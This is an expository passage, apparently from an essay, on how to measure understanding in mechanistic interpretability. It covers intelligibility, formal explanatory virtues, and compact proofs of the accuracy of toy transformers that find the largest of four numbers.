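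The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. One sign of intelligibility is that they can see roughly what follows from the theory without calculating it exactly. For example, they can see that heating a gas in a closed container raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. Blind search fails this standard because it consists entirely of exact calculation. An electrician meets it by seeing at a glance that switching off the corridor's hub will also disable the burglar alarm. But a theory can be intelligible to one scientist and not to another with different training. Gurushankar and Grover ask for a program partly to avoid this dependence on the user's skills.

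A third approach judges the explanation instead of the person who has it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) collects the qualities that philosophers of science look for in explanations and gives formulas for many of them. The paper was prompted partly by a case in which two groups of researchers gave seemingly valid but incompatible explanations of the same model.

One of these qualities is co-explanation, which measures how well an explanation connects separate observations. Suppose an explanation gives each of two lamps a 50% chance of being on, but also implies that they are always on or off together. The chance that both are on is then 50%, compared with 25% if the lamps were unrelated. The ratio is 2, which is one bit of co-explanation. Another quality is being hard to vary, which means that no small change to the explanation improves its fit to the data by more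 than it adds in complexity.

The 2021 definition covers some of this indirectly. A program with a separate trick for each target needs more bits than one that derives all its answers from a single idea, so the limit on *M* favours unifying explanations. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't combine their explanatory virtues into one score, and they acknowledge that some can conflict, such as accuracy and simplicity. They also say that how to measure simplicity in this field is an open question. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), interpretability researchers still lack something more basic, a shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

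### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Compact proofs do best of the four methods that Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes turning an explanation of a network into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof shorter. The paper measures length mainly by the number of calculations needed to check the proof, so a proof that tries every input counts as very long. This measure penalizes blind search, which the limit on *M* fails to do.

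They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks got 99.92% of sequences right on average. They attended more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and then copied whatever they attended to.

The simplest proof runs a network on all 16.8 million possible sequences. A shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain simpler sequences, made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on the original sequence. The shortest proofs also use the rest of the explanation, for instance by replacing the attention scores with their single strongest pattern. The table shows four of the 102 proof strategies. Its last column gives how many free parameters would still be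 needed to describe the behaviour if the proof's assumptions held.

| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy guaranteed | Parameters left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

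Proofs that left less unexplained tended to be shorter, but they also gave weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues think this is partly because their explanation isn't completely faithful to the networks. For a given type of proof, the guarantee was stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

The main obstacle is noise. Each simplification introduces a small error, and a proven guarantee has to hold even if the errors combine in the worst possible way, though they may mostly cancel. After several simplifications, the guaranteed accuracy can fall to almost nothing. Gross and colleagues tested only toy networks, and nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for large models.

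A proof about what a network does now can also leave out what someone needs to know to change it. Suppose we want one of these networks to report the *smallest* number. The explanation suggests a single intervention, reversing the attention scores so that smaller numbers get more attention. But the networks copy numbers below 7 unreliably. A proof about the largest number can count every sequence containing only such numbers as a mistake, because these sequences make up only about 0.01% of the total. The smallest of the four numbers is below 7 in 37% of sequences, so the altered network would probably make many mistakes that the proof gave no reason to expect.
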